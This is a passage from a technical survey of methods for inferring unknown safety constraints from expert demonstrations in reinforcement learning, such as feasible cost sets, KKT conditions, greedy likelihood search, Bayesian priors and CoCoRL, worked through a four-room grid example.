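It is positive when the expert could have earned more by taking *a*. The cost advantage, *Q*ᶜ(*s*,*a*) − *V*ᶜ(*s*), has the same definition with cost in place of reward. A cost function belongs to the feasible set if it meets these conditions:

- Any action that the expert takes has a cost advantage of zero.
- Any untaken action with a positive reward advantage has a positive cost advantage.
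- Any other untaken action has a cost advantage of zero or less.

The condition on untaken actions with a positive reward advantage uses the same reasoning as the argument from better trajectories. The expert passed up an action that would have earned more reward, so taking it must have violated a constraint.

The condition on the other untaken actions goes further than the evidence. C and D have negative reward advantages, and the expert's behaviour is consistent with any cost for them. Yue and colleagues make them costless because they define the feasible set to include only cost functions that penalise as few actions as possible. This is a preference for the minimal constraint, and a learner would have to drop the condition to claim only what the demonstrations prove.

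Yue and colleagues also write every feasible cost function in one form:

$$c=A^{r}\zeta+(E-\gamma P)V^{c}.$$

This is easier to read after a short derivation. The expected total cost of taking an action is its immediate cost plus the discounted cost of what follows:

$$Q^c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

Rearranging gives

$$c(s,a)=\bigl[Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)\bigr]+V^c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

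The last two terms appear in the compact formula as (*E* − γ*P*)*V*ᶜ. *P* averages *V*ᶜ over the possible next states, and *E* assigns *V*ᶜ(*s*) to every action available in *s*. The term in square brackets is the cost advantage, which appears in the formula as *A*ʳζ. The multiplier ζ is never negative and can differ between state-action pairs. It must be positive wherever an untaken action has a positive reward advantage, so those actions always carry extra cost.

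For a hard constraint, a safe expert incurs no cost, so *V*ᶜ is zero and the formula reduces to *c* = *A*ʳζ. In the four rooms, the reward advantages are +2 for A, 0 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D. The cost of A is therefore 2ζ, which can be any positive number. Costs can't be negative, so ζ must be zero for C and D.

For a soft constraint, *V*ᶜ is the expert's expected total cost from each state onwards. The second term is then a form of potential shaping, which shifts every policy's total cost by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how policies compare.

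The conditions don't work for every expert. The earlier soft rule let the expert use A on one trip in four. A has a cost of 1 and B a cost of 0, so the expert's average cost is 0.25. The expert takes both routes, but neither has a cost advantage of zero. This is why, when the constraint is soft, Yue and colleagues require an expert who doesn't randomise.

### What the feasible cost set takes for granted

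The formula requires the expert's policy in every state it covers, but recordings show only the states the expert visited. This matters for F and G. To calculate the reward advantage of entering F, the learner must know what the expert would do after getting there.

Suppose the learner could find out what the expert would do if placed in F. If the expert would walk on into G, then G is safe, and the forbidden step must be the one into F. If the expert would turn back, then the step into G is forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have taken that shorter way out. Either answer identifies the forbidden step, which the recorded trips through B could not do. If every way out of F breaks the rule, the expert has no policy there, and Yue and colleagues leave F out of the analysis.

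So the feasible cost set can be more precise than Chou and colleagues' guaranteed unsafe set, but it requires more information. Yue and colleagues don't assume the learner has all of this information at the start. They estimate the expert's policy and the transition probabilities by exploring and counting, and they bound how much errors in those estimates can distort the costs. The version published in 2025 offers two ways to direct the exploration, neither of which is available to a learner that has only a fixed set of recordings. One explores wherever doing so most reduces the error bound, and the other also limits itself to policies that might plausibly be optimal.

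Ties also require care. Suppose a second route of length 4 is as good as the one through B. Its reward advantage is zero, so the formal conditions give no reason to forbid it. This is correct, because an optimal expert with two equally good routes may always take the same one.

However, the 2024 version of the paper gives an informal explanation next to a picture of a grid world, and there Yue and colleagues claim that a policy with the same reward as the expert's must break the constraint if its trajectory doesn't overlap with the expert's. This contradicts their own lemma. A poster for the 2025 version corrects it: Yue and colleagues now write that policies with the same or lower reward may or may not break the constraint. (With a noisy expert, a tie would be informative. Someone who chose between the two routes at random would miss one of them on ten trips in a row only about once in a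 thousand tries.)

### Finding the boundary from optimality conditions

Yue and colleagues also prove that, under a soft constraint, the expert's total cost must exactly equal the threshold if some action the expert doesn't take has a positive reward advantage. If the cost were below the threshold, the expert would have taken that action some of the time to get more reward.

A constraint that holds a solution back in this way is called binding, or tight. For smooth problems, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations that an optimal solution has to satisfy, give a way to detect it. Write *R*(ξ) for the reward of a trajectory ξ and *g*(ξ) ≤ 0 for the unknown constraint. Leaving out the known constraints, which add similar terms, the conditions are

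$$\nabla R(\xi)=\lambda\,\nabla g(\xi),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,g(\xi)=0,\qquad g(\xi)\le 0 .$$

The gradient ∇*R* points in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. At an optimum, the constraint must block that direction. The condition λ*g* = 0 means the multiplier λ can be positive only where *g* is zero, on the boundary. So if the reward is still rising where the expert stopped, and no known limit explains it, the learner has found a point on the boundary of the unknown constraint.

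A robot moves along a line with reward −(*x* − 10)², which is highest at 10, but it stops at 6. The slope of the reward there is 8, so going a little further would have increased the reward, and some constraint must have its boundary at exactly 6. If the robot had stopped at 10, the slope would have been zero and the learner would have learned nothing about the constraints. The learner recovers only the product λ∇*g*, which is 8 here. This shows which way the constraint blocks the robot, but λ and the scale of *g* remain unknown.

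This approach doesn't need a large sample of better trajectories. It also works when the demonstration is only a local optimum, so that no small change would improve it. It avoids the grid, which Chou and colleagues call the largest shortcoming of their own method. A grid with ten divisions for each joint of a seven-jointed robot arm would have ten million cells.

Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, apply the KKT conditions to a robot with linear dynamics, a quadratic reward and constraints with flat boundaries. Each constraint has the form *a*ᵀ*x* ≤ *b*, where *a* is an unknown vector. If the learner knows how many constraints there are and which states touch each one, *n* linearly independent states on a boundary are enough to recover it exactly in an *n*-dimensional space. In a plane, two points fix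 a line. The states that don't touch the boundary show which side of it is allowed. If *b* is also unknown, the learner recovers *a* and *b* up to a common scale, which doesn't change the constraint.

The learner usually doesn't know which states touch a boundary. In that case, Papadimitriou and Li look for the constraint and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions while keeping every demonstration on the allowed side. They alternate between solving for the multipliers with the constraint fixed and solving for the constraint with the multipliers fixed. Each step is a least-squares problem, which is quick to solve. The procedure converges to a solution that neither step can improve, though a different starting point might lead to a better one.

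The number of constraints is also usually unknown, so the method adds them one at a time until adding another would improve the fit by no more than a set amount. By default, it always adds at least one, so unless the user changes the starting value, it would assign a constraint even to an expert who had none.

Papadimitriou and Li tested the method on a navigation task in a plane with two straight boundaries, using one to ten demonstrations. The inferred boundaries were more accurate with more demonstrations. In one run with a single noisy demonstration, the method misplaced one boundary. Papadimitriou and Li chose starting points so that the trajectories would press against both boundaries, and they warn that inference can be inaccurate when the demonstrations never touch a constraint.

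If the learner assumes a flat boundary, it can forbid everything on the far side, including points much deeper than Theorem 1 allows. These extra prohibitions come from the assumed shape, as they did with the cut-off point in the corridor. If the real obstacle is a pillar, the learner also forbids the open floor behind it.

### Asking for the next demonstration

If demonstrations are informative only where they touch a constraint's boundary, it makes sense to ask for ones that will touch it somewhere new. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) lets the learner choose where the next demonstration starts and ends.

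The learner first looks for boundary points in the demonstrations. For each time step, it tries to satisfy the KKT conditions without any unknown constraint. If it can't, the robot must have been on the boundary at that moment. The test may miss some boundary points, but it produces no false positives. The learner then estimates, up to scale, the direction in which the constraint blocks the robot at each point.

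The learner fits a Gaussian process to these points and directions. This is a statistical model that estimates a function everywhere and measures how uncertain each estimate is. The learner draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the point on each one's boundary where the model is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should press against the boundary at that point. It does this in two ways, because the right choice depends on whether the obstacle bulges outwards or curves inwards there. The expert demonstrates the new tasks, and the learner updates its model and repeats the process.

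Qiu and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that picks starts and goals at random. They sampled thousands of points and checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a point was safe.

| Simulated system | Random tasks | Chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, obstacle 1 | 97.9% | 99.96% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 2 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 3 | 94.9% | 99.6% |
| Quadcopter | 94.2% | 99.2% |
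| Point mass in three dimensions | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Point mass in a plane, hardest obstacle | 96.9% | 97.6% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks cut the error from 5.8% to 0.8%. The gain was smallest on the last row, where the obstacle is a rectangle. Both methods did well deep inside the obstacles and differed mostly near the edges, where a mistake is most likely to affect a path. The method also did better than the baseline on a seven-jointed arm, both in simulation and on a real arm. Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the arm because seven dimensions are hard to sample.

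These are good results under favourable conditions. The learner was given the exact reward, and in simulation a solver supplied demonstrations that were locally optimal by construction. A person might also find the requests awkward to carry out. The learner requests starts and goals close to the suspected boundary, so the experiments required only a 55% chance of safety for most of them, and 30% for some. If a requested start is inside the obstacle, the expert can't give a safe demonstration from it.

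The result is also no longer a proof, because only the boundary points follow from the expert's optimality. The Gaussian process interpolates between them on the assumption that the constraint varies smoothly.

### Whether the proved set is enough to act on

The obvious objection is that a guarantee is of little use if it covers too little. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their guaranteed unsafe set tends to be much smaller than the true one. An agent that avoids only the cells proved unsafe may enter the rest of an obstacle.

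In the example of F and G, neither room is in the guaranteed unsafe set, so an agent that avoids only that set will take the route through both, because its length of 3 beats B. The agent is then certain to break the rule, on the one route that the expert's behaviour had already ruled out. The agent can avoid this mistake by keeping the full list of conditions and refusing any route that violates one of them. But the list doesn't help if some later task has a route through F alone.

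The limit in Theorem 1 wouldn't make the robot any less safe if the learner had proved the entire outer ring unsafe. A robot that starts outside the obstacle and moves at most Δ*x* per step can't get deep inside without first landing in that ring. The proved set is dangerous to rely on because it has gaps in the ring, and new demonstrations can close some of them.

It also helps to describe the constraint in terms of the quantity it depends on. In another of Chou and colleagues' experiments, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips wherever the slope is 0.05 or more. They divided the range of slopes, rather than the map, into cells and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. Each cell of slopes covers every equally steep place on the map, not just one location.

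The region the expert showed to be safe can also be too small. Papadimitriou and Li compared their method with one that Chou, Ozay and Berenson published in 2020, which certifies only rectangles around the demonstrated trajectories. With ten demonstrations, the earlier method missed most of the allowed space. Papadimitriou and Li's method, which assumes straight boundaries, recovered most of that space and wrongly allowed about the same share of the unsafe region.

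Defenders of this view can reply that the proved set is meant to separate what the expert's behaviour establishes from what users have to assume, not to capture the whole rule. Different users can then make different assumptions about the rest. For instance, Chou and colleagues added a preference for smooth shapes and recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error, though nothing guarantees that the preference would be right elsewhere.

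The agent still has to decide whether to enter the unknown cells. If someone locks B in the original four rooms, an agent that forbids only A goes through C and reaches the goal safely. If C had been dangerous, the demonstrations would have been the same, and the agent would still have gone through it.

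## Second view: prefer the smallest constraint that explains the expert

Researchers who favour small constraints would also send the agent through C, but they can give a reason for it. In their view, a rule is worth inferring only if it explains behaviour that would otherwise be surprising. It is surprising that an expert would take a route of length 4 when one of length 2 is open, and a ban on A explains it. Once A is banned, the choice of B over two longer routes needs no further explanation, so the learner should infer only {A}.

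With a strictly optimal expert, {A} fits the demonstrations no better than {A, C, D}, so the preference for {A} comes from a belief that people are allowed to do most of what they don't do. A learner that instead treats every set of forbidden states as equally likely gives each state an even chance of being forbidden. Few buildings or roads have half their area off limits, but on a map of 81 squares this learner would expect about 40 forbidden squares before seeing any demonstrations. It would put the chance of 20 or fewer below one in 100,000.

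### Adding one prohibition at a time

The direct way to prefer small constraints is to penalize each prohibition and search for the set with the best penalized score. Scobee and Sastry considered this but decided the search would take too long. Their 9-by-9 grid has 92 possible single prohibitions, which combine into about 5 × 10²⁷ sets. They also considered choosing from a short library of plausible constraints, which requires someone to know in advance what the rule might look like. Their method instead adds single prohibitions one by one.

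A single prohibition can rule out a state, an action or a feature, which is any property that several states or actions share, such as the colour of the ground. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The law on a particular road may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be unable to exceed 4 m/s². The method treats both limits as constraints, although one is legal and the other physical.

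The search goes as follows:

1. Work out how a noisily optimal expert would behave under the prohibitions found so far. At the start there are none.
2. For each remaining candidate, calculate the proportion of that expert's trips that would break it at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that a real demonstration breaks, and pick the one with the highest proportion from the rest.
4. Check how much closer the new prohibition brings the predicted trips to the demonstrated ones. If the improvement is above a threshold, keep it and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

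An existing algorithm could count how often an expert would visit each state, but it would count a trip that crosses the same state five times as five visits. Scobee and Sastry changed it to count each trip once, because a single visit is enough to break a rule. If the prohibitions leave a state with no permitted action, their method also forbids any action that is certain to lead there, and repeats this until nothing changes.

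In the four-room example, seven of the ten noisy trips described earlier go through B and three go through C, so the demonstrations rule out both as candidate constraints. Of the other two, A lies on 83% of the trips an unconstrained expert would make and D on 1.5%, so the method picks A. When it recalculates with A closed, D's share rises to 9%.

Step 4 measures the improvement by the fall in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This fall equals the rise in the average log-likelihood per trip, so it is 1.78 for A and 0.094 for D. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, the method keeps A, narrowly rejects D, and returns the true rule.

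### What the greedy choice guarantees

Picking the best candidate at each step may not give the best combination. Suppose rooms P and Q each lie on 40% of the expected trips, and no trip uses both. Hallway X lies on half of the trips through P, half of the trips through Q, and another 2% of trips that use neither room. The method picks X first because its total, 42%, is the highest. The next pick, P or Q, adds only the 20% that X hasn't removed. The two picks remove 62% of the expected trips, while P and Q together would have removed 80%.

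This is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, in which one chooses a fixed number of overlapping sets so that together they cover as much as possible. No known algorithm solves large cases of it both exactly and quickly, but the greedy choice can't do too badly. Scobee and Sastry carry the standard guarantee over to constraints. After *i* picks,

$$P(\text{trips removed})\;\ge\;\Bigl[1-\Bigl(\frac{i-1}{i}\Bigr)^{i}\Bigr]\;P(\text{trips that the best } i \text{ picks would remove}).$$

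The term in brackets is 1 for one pick, 0.75 for two and about 0.70 for three, and it never falls below 0.63. In the example, the method is guaranteed to remove at least 60% of trips with two picks, and it removed 62%.

The guarantee covers how much undemonstrated behaviour the method rules out, not whether the prohibitions are true. Ruling out undemonstrated behaviour is also what leads a learner to forbid too much, and only the threshold in step 4 keeps the set of prohibitions small.

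### What the search found in experiments

In the grid world, the method found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then forbidden squares. All were true constraints, but it missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left.

The other experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and allowed only these squares as candidate constraints. The method detected the obstacle in the middle but marked only some of its squares, which were enough to make the rest unlikely places to walk on the way to the goal. It also marked three free squares. Scobee and Sastry say that a lower threshold would be needed to fill in the obstacle, but could also add more false squares.

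*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, which extends the method to random outcomes, has a similar stopping problem. In its grid world, the first three prohibitions raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth was still a true constraint, so a learner that stopped when the gains fell off would have missed it. Continuing to the sixth would have added a false constraint, which lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

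### A penalty inside a neural network

Anwar and colleagues wanted the same preference in a neural network, which has no list of candidates to add one by one. They add a penalty to the log-likelihood:

$$R(\theta)=-\delta\sum_{\tau\,\in\,\mathcal D\,\cup\,\mathcal S}\bigl|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\bigr| .$$

𝒟 is the set of demonstrations, 𝒮 is the set of trips sampled from the current policy, and ζ_θ(τ) is again the network's score for a whole trip. The weight δ is fixed and is at least 0 but less than 1. The penalty grows as scores fall below 1. Anwar and colleagues say this encourages the network to choose the fewest constraints that explain the expert. They set δ to 0.5 for a grid world and a simulated two-legged runner, and to 0.6 for the four-legged "ant".

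However, the formula charges for each trip with a low score instead of for each prohibition, and in the four rooms this makes a large difference. Take a room that the policy visits with frequency *p* and the expert never visits. The likelihood pushes the logarithm of the room's score down with strength *p*. If the penalty is an average over trips, as the likelihood is, it pushes back with strength δ*p*ζ, where ζ is the room's current score. The net push is

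$$-\,p\,(1-\delta\,\zeta).$$

Since δ and ζ are both less than 1, the net push is always downwards. With δ = 0.5 and a score near 1, the penalty halves the push against D from 0.090 to 0.045, but D's score still falls. It also halves the push against A, because the push and the penalty are both proportional to how often the policy goes there. If the penalty is a sum, as in the formula, more sampled trips make it stronger. But a penalty strong enough to keep D open would also keep A open if their scores were equal.

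This calculation assumes that the learner can set each room's score separately. In a real network, raising the scores of visited states also raises the scores of similar states, so the penalty may help more. Stopping training early can also help. The policy goes through A very often at first, so A's score falls quickly while D's falls slowly, and training may end before D's has fallen far. Gaurav and colleagues end their loop as soon as the policy's behaviour is close enough to the expert's, which limits how long the scores of safe states can keep falling.

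The experiments don't show how much the penalty contributes. In their ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each part does, Anwar and colleagues found that the reweighting of old trajectories and the rule for discarding them both matter, but they never removed the penalty. Two simpler learners forbade too much when Anwar and colleagues moved their constraints to new robots, but those learners differ from the full method in more than the penalty. The published settings also set the weight of the entropy bonus to zero in every experiment. That bonus is one of the main causes of a policy visiting safe states that the expert avoids, so without it the penalty had less to correct than the theory suggests.

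### A flat charge for each room

A penalty that doesn't depend on visits works better in the example. Suppose that, for each room it forbids, the learner subtracts 2 from the log-likelihood of the ten trips.

| Forbidden rooms | Log-likelihood | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −24.85 | 0 | −24.85 |
| D | −24.70 | 2 | −26.70 |
| A | −7.08 | 2 | −9.08 |
| A and D | −6.13 | 4 | −10.13 |

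Forbidding A gains 17.8 units and adds a penalty of 2, so A stays forbidden. Forbidding D as well gains only 0.94 and adds another penalty of 2, so the learner allows D, and the true rule now has the best score.

Subtracting 2 units for each room in a set multiplies the set's probability by *e*⁻², or 0.135, per room. This penalty is equivalent to a prior, a belief held before seeing any trips, that each room has a 12% chance of being forbidden. When every set starts out equally likely, the posterior, or updated belief after the ten trips, is 72% for {A, D} and 28% for {A}. With the 12% prior, it is 26% for {A, D} and 74% for {A}.

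A prior can therefore encode a graded preference for small constraints, but several constraint learners use priors to encode quite different preferences.

### What different priors do with C and D

Chou and colleagues' integer program can use an energy function to give each set in the version space a number, then return the set with the lowest one. For example, they prefer smooth shapes, on the assumption that neighbouring cells are usually both forbidden or both allowed. Suppose the rooms lie along a corridor in the order A, B, C, D, and the energy is the number of neighbouring pairs in which only one room is forbidden. Then {A} has an energy of 1 and each of the other three sets has more. But if the order is C, A, B, D, then {A} has an energy of 2 and {A, C} has an energy of 1, so the learner also forbids C, which shows that the smoothest constraint isn't always the smallest. Scobee and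 Sastry object that Chou and colleagues don't say how to decide which ranking is right.

In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) keep a probability distribution over constraints and update it with the demonstrations. Their method can learn from fragments of a trip or from unconnected state-action pairs. It also works with suboptimal experts and random outcomes. They report that it produces more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods.

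A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which doesn't change where the demonstrations give no evidence. If the expert is strictly optimal and the prior gives each room a 50% chance of being forbidden, C and D are still at 50% after a thousand trips, and a prior of 12% would likewise stay at 12%. The learner still has to assume something about C and D, but its output at least shows that the answer came from an assumption.

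In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues also argue for a distribution, because a single best estimate may be wrong. Their method, variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), approximates one in large continuous problems. Subramanian and colleagues criticize this line of work because the learner usually gives the agent the average of the distribution. The average may be looser than the true constraint, and it doesn't show whether it is based on ten demonstrations or ten thousand.

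Their confidence-aware method uses a low estimate instead of the average. They imagine asking many people whether a trip, such as a lane change on a motorway, is safe, and estimate the fraction who would say yes. The learner describes its uncertainty about that fraction with a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. A neural network compares the trip with each expert trip, and the results add up to a count of evidence for and against its safety. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method uses the largest value that the true fraction meets or exceeds with that probability under the learner's distribution.

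This table gives that value for a trip with nothing counted against it.

| Evidence for safety | 30% confidence | 70% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 expert trip | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 10 expert trips | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 100 expert trips | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first row shows what happens to a room like C when the network finds no evidence either way. At 30% confidence the room gets a fairly high score, and at 90% it is close to forbidden. So the user's choice of confidence determines how close the room is to being forbidden, even though the demonstrations are the same.

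Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two motorway tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. With the confidence set to 70%, the policy broke the true constraint on fewer than 30% of trips for every robot except the pendulum, which was hard for all the methods. In a test with a simulated walker and 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

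They treat the low violation rates as confirmation that, with the chosen confidence, the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. This evidence is only indirect, because a policy trained under too loose a constraint can still have few violations if the reward gives it no reason to do what the learned constraint fails to forbid. For example, if D were truly forbidden and the learner had forbidden only A, the agent would still take B and break no rule.

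The method in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* treats states as suspect only if they are on trips that beat the expert's, so C and D are not among its training examples. But it trains a classifier to estimate the probability that any state is safe, and forbids every state below a cut-off. The classifier scores C and D too, based on how closely they resemble A or B. If C looks like A, the learner may forbid it with no evidence about C itself.

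### When two sets are equally small

The smallest constraint isn't always unique. If we add back the route of length 3 through rooms F and G, at least one of those rooms must be forbidden. {A, F} and {A, G} then each explain the expert's choice of B with two prohibitions.

A learner that has to return a single set will still pick one, possibly for a poor reason. Suppose F also lies on a separate route of length 7 that avoids G. Forbidding F then removes one more undemonstrated route than forbidding G does. After the ten noisy trips, this makes {A, F} more probable than {A, G}, by 58% to 42%, so a maximum-likelihood learner returns it. Both sets forbid two rooms, so the learner breaks the tie by likelihood and chooses the set that closes more of the routes the expert might have taken.

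The wrong choice can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. If G is the unsafe room, an agent that has learned {A, F} will walk into G when a task has a short route through G alone. Minimality also rules out {A, F, G}, the only one of the three sets that would keep the agent safe whichever room is dangerous.

A defender of small constraints can reply that the problem is returning only one set. With the 12% prior, a learner that keeps the whole distribution gives F a 61% chance of being forbidden and G a 46% chance, and an agent with access to those numbers can avoid both. But the agent must then act on probabilities, which loses the simplicity that made the smallest set attractive.

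### How the map changes the answer

What counts as one prohibition depends on how the map divides up the world. Suppose a more detailed map divides room A into eleven squares side by side, and a walker can cross any one of them on a route of length 2. The danger and the expert's ten trips are the same as before, but each square now accounts for only about 9% of the trips an unconstrained expert would make, and forbidding one square improves the fit by 0.0935 per trip. That is below Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so their method stops before forbidding anything.

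Forbidding all eleven squares would improve the fit by 4.0 per trip, far more than the threshold requires on average. The greedy method misses this because it tests one square at a time, and walkers turned away from one square can use the next. If there had been ten squares, forbidding the first would have improved the fit by 0.103, enough to pass the test, and the method would have gone on to forbid the rest.

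Features are one answer to this problem. If all eleven squares share a feature, such as a wet floor, "no wet floor" is a single candidate and the method picks it at once. The result then depends on whether someone listed the right feature. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* studies the division itself, using a simulated pendulum to test how the choices made in approximating a continuous system with a table of states affect the accuracy of the inferred constraints. Such a study can show users that their table is too crude, but it doesn't give them a division that works for every problem.

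### Who sets the price of a prohibition

In the four rooms, any charge between 0.94 and 17.8 units gives the right answer. The demonstrations aren't enough to find that range, because they don't establish whether D is safe. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 after comparing how many false constraints different thresholds produced in a grid where they knew the true constraints. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) has its own selection threshold and reports results for 0.2, the value that gave the fewest false constraints. At that value, the method almost never added a false constraint, even with few demonstrations. But someone who has only recordings of an expert doesn't know the true constraints, so they can't choose a threshold by counting false ones.

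Scobee and Sastry compare the improvement per trip with their threshold, because the probability of a whole set of demonstrations depends on how many there are. Repeating the same behavior therefore doesn't help a constraint pass the threshold. If the expert avoids D on a hundred trips instead of ten, the total evidence grows to 9.4 units, or odds of about 12,500 to 1, but the improvement per trip is still 0.094 and the method still leaves D open. If D really is forbidden, the method won't detect it from this task, however many trips are recorded.

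With a flat penalty of 2 units for the whole set of trips, evidence can build up, and the learner would forbid D after 22 trips without a visit. But the learner can forbid too much if it is wrong about the expert's noise. If the expert always takes B and the learner expects occasional trips through C and D, the learner would forbid C after eight trips and D after sixteen. The threshold of 0.1 per trip would fail even sooner, because the learner would forbid both after the first trip.

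One reply is that the exact charge has little effect on the most important constraints. The range from 0.94 to 17.8 is wide because the evidence against A is so strong, and only borderline cases like D are sensitive to the charge. Another reply is to hold out some of the demonstrations and choose the charge that predicts them best. This works with a noisy expert, because a held-out trip will eventually go through D and contradict the ban on it. If the expert always takes B, every held-out trip does too, and the test favours forbidding C and D.

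### Hazards that no task came near

The most serious objection is that a small constraint can be unsafe, because it includes only dangers that the expert had a reason to approach. An agent that has learned {A} will go through C when someone locks B, even if C is dangerous. Scobee and Sastry's method likewise missed the diagonal ban, which an agent with a goal in the top-left corner would probably break on its first move.

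Defenders can answer that a learner has no better option with these demonstrations, because nothing in them singles out C. They can also have the learner ask for more information. Qiu and colleagues note that earlier methods could plan around uncertainty about a constraint but did not try to reduce it, whereas their own method does so by requesting new demonstrations. Papadimitriou and colleagues list such requests among the advantages of keeping a distribution over constraints. When that distribution shows that the estimate for C rests only on the prior, the learner can request a demonstration of a task on which B is closed.

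The extra information can also come from people's preferences. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes a learner that uses people's preferences between groups of demonstrations, including how strongly they prefer one group to another. The strength of a preference indicates how serious a violation is, which a recording of perfect behaviour can't show. If one group contained a trip through C, a user could rate that group lower, giving the learner evidence about C that the expert's own trips could never provide.

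If nobody is available to ask, an agent facing a locked door to B has to decide whether reaching the goal is worth a 12% chance of breaking a rule, or whatever chance the prior implies. The answer depends on what would go wrong in C. An agent given only the set {A} can't make that judgement, because the set is the same whether the chance that C is forbidden was 12% or zero.

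## Third view: treat whatever was not shown to be safe as unsafe

With B locked, suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points, a trip through C earns 5 after subtracting for the length of the route, and staying put earns nothing. Suppose also that entering C, if it is forbidden, does 1,000 points of harm because the robot breaks or someone gets hurt. The agent should then go through C only if the chance that C is forbidden is below 0.5%, so at 12% it should stay where it is. If the expert always takes the best permitted route, more recordings of the original task can't lower that 12%.

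When violations are this much worse than lost reward, it makes sense to let the agent do only what the demonstrations show to be safe. In the four rooms, it may use only B. A maximum-likelihood learner can end up with the same rule, but by treating the expert's absence from C and D as evidence against them. Under this view, the ban on C and D is a precaution and doesn't imply that either room is dangerous.

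*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) defines a state as guaranteed safe if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations marks it as safe. Of the four rooms, only B meets this test. Assumptions about the constraint's shape can enlarge the guaranteed safe set. For instance, in the corridor with rooms ordered A, B, C, D, the cut-off rule also makes C and D guaranteed safe.

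A cautious agent with no permitted route left can't always stop safely. Stopping a car on a motorway, for example, may be as dangerous as anything the learner has forbidden.

### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns this caution into a method called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). It learns from several experts who obey the same constraints but have different goals, such as drivers heading for different streets. The learner doesn't know these goals.

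Someone first has to supply a list of features, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe each state-action pair. One feature might record whether the car is over the speed limit. We write *f*(π) for the list of expected discounted feature totals under a policy π. The method assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights φ, so *J*꜀(π) = φᵀ*f*(π).

Now take demonstrated policies π₁ to π_k, all of them safe, and a new policy π whose feature totals are a weighted average of theirs. The weights λᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The new policy is safe too:

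$$J_c(\pi)=\phi^{\top}f(\pi)=\phi^{\top}\sum_i\lambda_i f(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i J_c(\pi_i)$$

$$\le\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon .$$

This works for any φ and any threshold ε, so the learner doesn't need to know either, and it works for several constraints at once. The new policy doesn't have to copy the experts' actions, as long as its feature totals match the average.

Here is an example with two features and three drivers, using shares of driving time in place of discounted totals.

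| | Time speeding | Time too close to another car | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Driver 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Driver 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| New policy | 0.08 | 0.11 | |

The new policy's features are a weighted average of the three drivers' features, so it lies inside the triangle they form. Suppose the true rule, which the learner doesn't know, is that twice the first share plus the second may not exceed 0.5. That sum is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the drivers and 0.27 for the new policy, so the new policy obeys the rule. Any other linear rule that all three drivers obey would also permit it.

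To search for policies like this one, CoCoRL turns the sides of the hull into constraints. With *x* for the time speeding and *y* for the time too close, the triangle's sides are

$$x+2y\ge 0.2,\qquad y-2x\le 0.1,\qquad 3x+y\le 0.6 .$$

A standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can then maximise any new reward within these three limits. The true rule is a single limit, but this mismatch is fine because we don't need to know how many true constraints there are to use the method.

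The first inequality rules out a driver who never speeds and never gets too close, because none of the three drivers drove that way and the learner has no information that less speeding is safer. CoCoRL doesn't assume that both features can only do harm, but a user who knows this could also allow any policy whose values for both features are no higher than those of some point in the triangle.

### What the method guarantees

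The safety guarantee requires that the demonstrated policies are safe, the costs are linear in the given features, and the learner knows each expert's feature totals exactly. The experts don't have to be good at their tasks. A driver who takes a pointless detour without breaking a rule still adds a safe point to the hull.

The proof doesn't use rewards, so the learner doesn't need them. Chou and colleagues' method needs both the reward and the dynamics to find trajectories that beat the expert's, but CoCoRL makes no such comparison. It only averages features over recordings, which doesn't require a model of how actions lead to new states. The agent needs a model, a simulator or practice only later, when it looks for a policy inside the hull.

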